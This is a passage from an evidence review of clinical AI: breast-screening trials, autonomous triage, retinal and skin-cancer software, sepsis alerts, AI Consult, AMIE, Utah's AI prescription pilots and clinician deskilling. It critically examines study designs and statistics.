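| Women then recalled | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every alert, but in practice radiologists accepted 48%. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, which the researchers plan to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

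The paper states that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because the paper counts an alert as accepted when one radiologist changes her assessment, and the other radiologist might already have flagged some of these women.

PRAIM's alerts were also far more precise than GEMINI's suggestions. Radiologists in PRAIM saw about 11 alerts per cancer found, while GEMINI's senior readers reviewed about 122 exams per cancer, partly because two people had already cleared every exam the software flagged. With such different precision, a reader who rejects 96% of suggestions in one system and half in another may be judging equally well in both.

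### How much of PRAIM's gain is due to the software

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each exam, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained more exams that were likely to be normal. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

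They estimated the chance that each exam would be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and whether the software had tagged the exam as normal. They used *overlap weighting*, which weights each exam by its estimated chance of being in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 80 of its 100 tagged exams with AI. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2, and each of the other 20 gets 0.8. Both sets have a total weight of 16, so tagged exams from this pair count equally in the two groups.

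| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls, so the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the weighting. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software, expecting no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check can't rule out a moderate bias.

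The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on the weighting. Its 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The software therefore seems likely to have helped radiologists find more cancers, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

It is less clear whether those women benefited. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show how much of the gain was overdiagnosis.

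Vara paid for the study and took part in its design, data collection, interpretation and writing. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and several participating radiologists were Vara customers. The researchers have published the anonymised data and the code, so others can check the adjustment.

### What happened to the exams tagged normal

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams that the software had tagged as normal, or about 1 in 7,700. The software also processed the control group's exams, but radiologists did not see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control exams that the software would have tagged as normal, or about 1 in 4,300.

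This could be a sign of over-reliance, with radiologists looking less carefully at exams marked "normal". The paper suggests that the tag may exploit automation bias to prevent needless recalls. But the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance, and they are not adjusted for who chose to use the software. Radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which does not suggest that they accepted the tag without question.

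Radiologists read the tagged exams faster, with a median time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert and 99 seconds for safety net exams. The study measured times only in the AI group, so it can't show how much time the tag saved. Radiologists would probably read the least suspicious mammograms quickly even without a tag.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams, a scenario they call "fictitious". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer exams to read, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. Total reading time would have fallen by less, about 43%, based on the study's average reading times of 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 for the others.

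In the AI group, leaving the tagged exams unread would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall but missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those exams. That is about 94 avoided false alarms for each missed cancer. The calculation leaves out any cancers in the tagged exams that both the software and the radiologists missed.

### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

MASAI, the only randomized trial among the four studies, included 105,934 women in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each exam a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Only one radiologist read most exams in this group. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

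*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results after two years of follow-up. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of earlier studies.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
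| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. If we ignore consensus meetings, this implies that about 88% of the exams in that group were read by only one radiologist.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's description of the result as 12% fewer interval cancers is accurate as a count.

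The trial was designed to test only whether AI was "non-inferior", which the researchers had defined before comparing the groups as ruling out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% meets that test. An 18% increase would be about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. A health service short of radiologists might well accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings, especially as the best estimate is a small reduction in interval cancers.

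Interval cancers are so rare that, if the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That is more than ten times the size of each group in MASAI.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous, with 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 larger tumours compared with 48. These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive, so they don't show that AI caused the difference.

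The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and overdiagnosis can contribute to that increase.

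AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these two groups apart. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancer in situ, where overdiagnosis is a greater concern.

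MASAI also tested the triage and the marks on the image together. Removing the second radiologist may have caused some cancers to be missed while the marks helped radiologists find others, and the trial measured only the net effect. A programme that adopted the triage without the marks might not get the same result.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against combining MASAI's detection rate with those of two other prospective studies, because the three studies addressed different questions. ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, replaced one of the two radiologists with software for every exam and found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI-STREAM gave software to radiologists in South Korea who already worked alone, so it did not test deferral.

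### AITIC: exams that the AI strategy leaves unread

In all these workflows, at least one radiologist looks at every mammogram. The Spanish trial AITIC instead evaluated a strategy in which software handles most exams without a radiologist, as ChestLink does with some chest X-rays. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied it to 31,301 women in Córdoba. The software, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, exams scoring 1 to 7 were reported as normal, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help.

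According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, two radiologists also read every exam without AI, so no woman depended on this strategy alone. The counts below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
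| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Its recall rate was 14.8% higher (9.0% to 20.6%). This whole interval lies above the 5% limit the researchers had set for an acceptable increase, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) and *Breast Imaging in Focus* (Bahl, 2026) both incorrectly report that it passed.

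The AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. Whether the extra recalls are worthwhile depends partly on how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous. The number of cancers in situ detected rose by 35%, compared with 10% for invasive cancers.

### What the paired design shows about missed cancers

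A paired design applies both strategies to the same exam, so each can reveal cancers that the other missed. Together they found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that the AI strategy had left unread. For the other 13, radiologists had read the exam with the software's help but had not recalled the woman.

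The software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, therefore gives an incomplete comparison in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). It compares the 11 cancers missed with Transpara to the 54 missed without it, but the AI strategy missed 24. With that figure, the comparison still favours the AI strategy, but by much less.

The 54 extra cancers also can't justify leaving exams unread, because the AI strategy found all of them in exams that radiologists read. Those gains came from helping radiologists with suspicious exams. A programme could give them the same help and still have one radiologist read the low-risk exams, as in MASAI. That radiologist might find some of the 11 cancers, though they were probably hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical reports that in 91% of these cases, only one of the two radiologists in the standard strategy had noticed the cancer.

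The direct trade-off is between those 11 cancers and the 39,834 readings the strategy avoided on low-risk exams. PRAIM recorded an average reading time of 39 seconds for exams tagged normal. At that rate, the avoided readings would take about 430 hours, or about 39 hours for each cancer found. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different software and some of the Spanish exams take longer to read.

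These slower exams used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin layers. They made up 45% of the exams but accounted for 9 of the 11 cancers in unread exams, so a score of 7 may be too high a cut-off for tomosynthesis, though the numbers are small. The gain in detection also came almost entirely from ordinary mammograms.

AITIC can't compare interval cancers between the strategies. If either strategy led to a diagnosis, the woman received treatment, so both had missed any cancer that appeared later. Both would therefore have the same number of interval cancers, even if one used alone would have had many more. A randomised trial avoids this problem because each woman's result depends on only one strategy, but no such trial has yet left exams unread.

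### Certification for autonomous triage

ScreenPoint Medical notes that Transpara's current European certificate does not cover autonomous use, but Vara now has a certificate for it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara's software may report clearly normal exams without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each remaining exam. Programmes can use the software subject to national guidelines. Vara cites PRAIM and seven years of monitoring in support.

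PRAIM supports this only indirectly, because radiologists in the study read every exam. Its calculation also assumed that two radiologists would still read each exam not tagged as normal. The certificate, as the company describes it, requires only one radiologist for those exams, an arrangement that PRAIM's calculation did not cover.

Vara says that a monitoring system called ATMON makes this safe by setting the threshold for each site, tracking changes in X-ray equipment and daily signs of performance, and returning the site to full reading by radiologists if those signs move outside fixed limits. The safeguard is sensible because the problem has occurred elsewhere. In GEMINI, the software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, and time and governance constraints prevented the recalibration that its maker had advised. *Diagnostic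 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google ran its system in the background at 12 sites, the scores shifted enough to require new thresholds. The Spanish researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, likewise call for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance before any programme leaves exams unread.

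Daily monitoring can quickly detect that a new machine has changed the software's scores or the share of exams it clears, but it is much less able to detect a rise in missed cancers. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, and the software would have tagged about 13,800 of their exams as normal. At the rate PRAIM's radiologists found cancers in exams tagged normal, those 13,800 would include two or three cancers. If the software got worse and that number doubled, most of the extra cancers would be found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening, because nobody would be reading the exams.

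Nash and colleagues suggest random checks for chest X-rays, but in breast screening a single site would find too few missed cancers this way to notice a change. If radiologists reread 10% of the cleared mammograms, they would expect to find about one missed cancer every four years. Programmes would have to combine the results of such checks, and their interval cancers, across many sites.

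## Explanations and deferral in other systems used on patients

Other systems already discharge patients, warn of emergencies or renew prescriptions, often without the later check on missed cases that breast screening provides. Some hand a case to a clinician when disease looks likely, and others when a photograph is unreadable or a patient's answers conflict.

### Eye screening and unreadable photographs

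Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the FDA approved IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first AI in any specialty to make a diagnosis autonomously. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy but gives no reasons that a clinician could check. If the result is positive, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the product, now called LumineticsCore, gives its result during the visit and sends it straight to the patient's health record.

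A separate part of the software checks image quality. If a photograph is too poor, the operator retakes it, and a patient who still has no usable photograph needs an ordinary eye examination. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of participants, and its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

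Those last two figures leave out the patients who got no result. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, and 23.8% have the disease, as in the trial. The software would refer about 268 people because it detected disease, correctly in about 199 cases, and another 39 because it couldn't read their photographs. If the unreadable share rose to 21%, total referrals would rise from about 307 to 430. Nearly half of those 430 would be people whose eyes the software had not assessed at all. (This assumes that unreadable photographs are equally common in healthy and diseased eyes.)

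Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Nurses often worked in rooms they couldn't darken, and they didn't have time to retake photographs. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason, so the software's cautious rule for rejecting images may have reduced the number of people screened.

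One nurse also told the researchers that she could still read some of the blurred images the software rejected. If she was right, a person looking at the same photographs could have settled some cases on the spot, without a specialist. Learning to defer would take account of what a person can read in an image, which a fixed quality threshold doesn't do. The usual formula also treats the clinician's time as the burden of deferral, whereas in Thailand much of the burden fell on patients.

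A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it does not show how often photographs were rejected. Retina specialists also checked every image, a safeguard that LumineticsCore does not have.

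Manufacturers have produced much of the newer evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which the maker of LumineticsCore funded, tested a version of that product for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. The company says over 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of a rival product, AEYE-DS, report three studies of it in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. For a clinic choosing between such products, it would be useful to know how often each gives no result in ordinary use, because trained trial staff probably take better photographs than busy nurses do.

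### DERM and skin cancer referrals

DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin lesions that might be cancer. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* describes how it is used in the urgent referral pathway (NICE advises the National Health Service, or NHS, on which technologies to use). If DERM rates a lesion as cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. If DERM rates it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice. Hospitals can choose whether to have a professional review the benign results.

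DERM therefore refers the lesions it rates as suspicious to a dermatologist, and these are not necessarily the ones with the least certain ratings. It refers a melanoma that it identifies with high confidence, but a dermatologist may not see one that it classifies with high confidence as a harmless mole.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. During that period, patients with black or brown skin must have an additional review by a professional. DERM is only for adults. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* allows hospitals to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* dates this advice to December 2025. The advice does not define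 local confidence, so two hospitals could stop requiring a dermatologist's review based on very different evidence.

NHS England says that DERM has so far performed similarly in patients with black or brown skin, but that these patients have had few cancers. The extra review is sensible because a small sample can hide a serious weakness. For example, if DERM had caught all 30 cancers in one group, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 88%.

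Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* (2025) reports the best-known performance figure, that DERM was 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. If these are the percentages of cleared patients who did not have cancer, about 2 in 1,000 patients cleared by DERM would have it, and about 11 in 1,000 cleared by dermatologists. This difference would be important if both groups had the same risk and the same share of patients was cleared. The share matters because a system can raise this percentage by clearing fewer people.

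The figure also looks less striking because few of these patients have cancer. pharmaphorum's *Skin Analytics' dermatology AI backed for NHS use* gives the company's own count of 15,500 cancers found among more than 165,000 patients, or about 9%, so clearing patients at random would be right about 91% of the time.

NICE's conclusions are more cautious. In passages quoted by Skin Analytics, NICE says that DERM may identify cancers about as accurately as dermatologists and could halve referrals to them. Patients who get a benign result usually have no biopsy, so a missed cancer may be discovered only when the lesion changes. A good safety study would follow discharged patients long enough to count the cancers DERM missed, as breast screening programmes do with interval cancers.

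### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis warning software leaves every decision to clinicians, but it can interrupt them so often that they stop paying attention. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's widely used health records software, calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a set level. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

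At the alert threshold studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already promptly treated most of the flagged patients who had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients with alerts.

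The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, although Epic had reported 76% to 83%. One reason for the gap may be that the model partly detects what doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's ranking was right only 53% of the time, close to chance, when counting only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own records, so the 2021 figures do not describe every hospital's system today.

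Results look much better in studies of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. A clinician who opens a TREWS alert either confirms that she suspects sepsis or dismisses the alert. In a study of five hospitals, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

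The patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have been easier to diagnose or less ill, so this result does not prove that the alert saved lives. In the invented example below, quick confirmation has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have unusual symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 30% of the unusual ones.

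| | Typical cases | Unusual cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| Not confirmed in time | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

The death rate is 5 points lower in the first row only because that row contains more of the typical cases. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they first appeared, but unrecorded differences between patients could still bias the result, as with the scores for the AI Clinician.

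Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would measure only the benefit of responding quickly, because every patient in it had an alert. Some clinicians might have responded just as quickly without TREWS. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on sepsis alerts in randomly chosen hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. They found about 15% fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days with the alerts on, after adjustment. The alerts used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and confusion, so the trial shows that sepsis alerts can save lives, but not that a more complicated model such as TREWS or Epic's would save more.

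### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult works on a similar principle but covers the whole clinic visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before she continues, though she still makes every decision.

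Penda spent months adjusting these alerts. In early tests, closing a red alert could trigger another check of an unfinished note, which produced a series of needless warnings. The model also gave red alerts when the patient's history lacked details that few clinicians in a busy clinic would have had time to record, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Clinicians had to request an earlier version by pressing a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

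The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors rated the records for errors. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

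These are large effects in an area with much room for improvement. But the doctors judged the notes rather than the visits, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer might appear to have made an error, which the tool could prevent by prompting them to write it down. Fuller notes could therefore explain part of the reduction in errors, probably more of it for history-taking than for treatment.

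The difference in patients' own reports was smaller and not statistically significant. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most people with minor illnesses recover anyway, so this measure could easily miss a real benefit. The study also can't show whether the reasons helped, because every alert included a written reason.

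Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths were judged potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts. Counting harmful advice alone would miss such failures, which only a human response could have prevented.

UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* notes that OpenAI funded the study and that it had not yet been peer reviewed. Several of the study's authors also worked for OpenAI or Penda. In its own account, OpenAI emphasizes the reductions in errors, but independent evidence that patients recover better would matter more.

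### AMIE and the chat before a visit

Google's AMIE is a language model that interviews patients first and then passes every case to a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent appointment. A human supervisor watched each chat and could stop it for safety reasons. The doctor then received a summary and the full transcript.

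No supervisor had to stop a chat. This is reassuring, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses as similar in quality, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

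Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), both from Google, present *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* as a step towards assessing AMIE in real care. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the chat improved care. It also did not show whether doctors who read AMIE's suggestions first would form fewer ideas of their own. The transcript does let a doctor check what the patient wrote, which a summary alone would not.

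### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became a test site for software from the company Doctronic that decides whether to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. The software may eventually make these decisions without a doctor involved beforehand. The state waived some of its legal requirements to allow the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the software must pass a request to a doctor if the case falls outside guidelines, looks complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The software cannot start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

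The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the software issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions per drug class. Even if 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

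TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The table shows the article's percentages as counts per 1,000 requests.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65: wanted more information |
| Software passed the request to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87: found this overly cautious |

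The doctor agreed with the software on about 85% of all requests. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The two figures may describe different kinds of decision, but the pilot figure is more relevant to patients in Utah.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favourable figure, with either the first or a second doctor approving 97% of the renewals the software recommended. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. Even at 97%, about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests had no doctor's approval on the information available.

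The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The most serious limitation, though, is that they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could agree with a decision that was reasonable on those facts but wrong for the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the software may have only a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, with no laboratory results or notes from recent visits. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the software finds no conflict in her answers and so does not pass her to a doctor. A reviewer looking at the same answers sees no problem either.

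The memorandum accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats, but recommends that Doctronic encourage rather than require patients to share their full records. It points out that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine blood tests, that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records, and that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. An estimated 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, so refusing a renewal can also do harm.

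That estimate overstates what faster renewals could achieve, because many people stop taking their medicines for other reasons. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost, account for about 30% of the problem. The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. In April, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Their reason is fair for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones.

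The memorandum also proposes rules for particular drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the software would ask the patient about bleeding, recent use of certain painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days, and twice a year after that. These rules do not depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so they help protect against mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The regular visits matter most, because they can reveal facts the patient did not know to report.

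About three months into the pilot, Utah reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team had found that people trying to trick the software might succeed, though the state thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state's *Healthcare AI* adds that an independent evaluation has begun, which should provide better evidence than the company's own reviews.

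Utah has extended the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots announced on 5 October, one for prescription renewals, one for exercise plans in pelvic physical therapy, and one in which software from Nolla Health prescribes new acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor will approve Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and within about a week for the next 400. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

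As in breast screening, such checks find rare errors slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 200 was unsafe, checking 10% of them would find about one unsafe prescription every two months. That may be acceptable for eight creams and gels whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be much too slow for a blood thinner.

### What happens to clinicians' own skill

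All of these arrangements assume that a clinician can judge the case when it reaches her. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that this ability may weaken. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

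Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

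The study did not assign patients at random. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those in the earlier period. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Loss of skill doesn't easily explain that unless the AI also failed to make up for it. A general change in patients or workload would explain both declines. The study gives good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it does not yet prove that using AI makes their unaided performance worse.

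AI Consult may have had the opposite effect. During the Nairobi study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors. Clinicians may also have learned which boxes to fill in, since missing vital signs alone could trigger a red alert. A tool that criticises a decision after the clinician makes it gives her practice and feedback, whereas one that marks the screen during a search may do part of the searching for her. This difference could affect clinicians' skill, but neither study tested that.

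Deferral changes a clinician's practice in another way, because she no longer sees the cases that the software settles. In the chest X-ray example from the first section, disease appears in 10% of all images but in 18% of those the software leaves for the radiologist. Practice might make her better at difficult cases, but she might also lose her sense of how much healthy lungs vary, or come to expect disease and raise more false alarms. She would then be less able to take over the whole workload if the software failed.

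If a clinician lost skill, the deferral rule would also be out of date. A rule based on her earlier record would keep sending her cases that the model now handles better than she does. The worked example in the theory section showed that a modest fall in her accuracy on deferred cases can remove most of the gain from deferral.

The random checks of cleared cases that Nash and colleagues recommend could also help protect clinicians' skill. If hospitals mixed those cases, unlabelled, into the usual workload, clinicians would stay familiar with ordinary patients, and hospitals could see whether clinicians' unaided accuracy was changing.

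## What clinicians say about trust in surveys and interviews

Doctors are more likely to worry that AI will erode trainees' clinical skills than their own. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of US physicians were concerned about medical students and residents losing skills, but only 28% were concerned about losing their own. Trainees may be at greater risk. But the gap is also a reason for caution when reading surveys about over-reliance, because a doctor can call it a serious risk without thinking she is prone to it herself.

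### Trust in acute care

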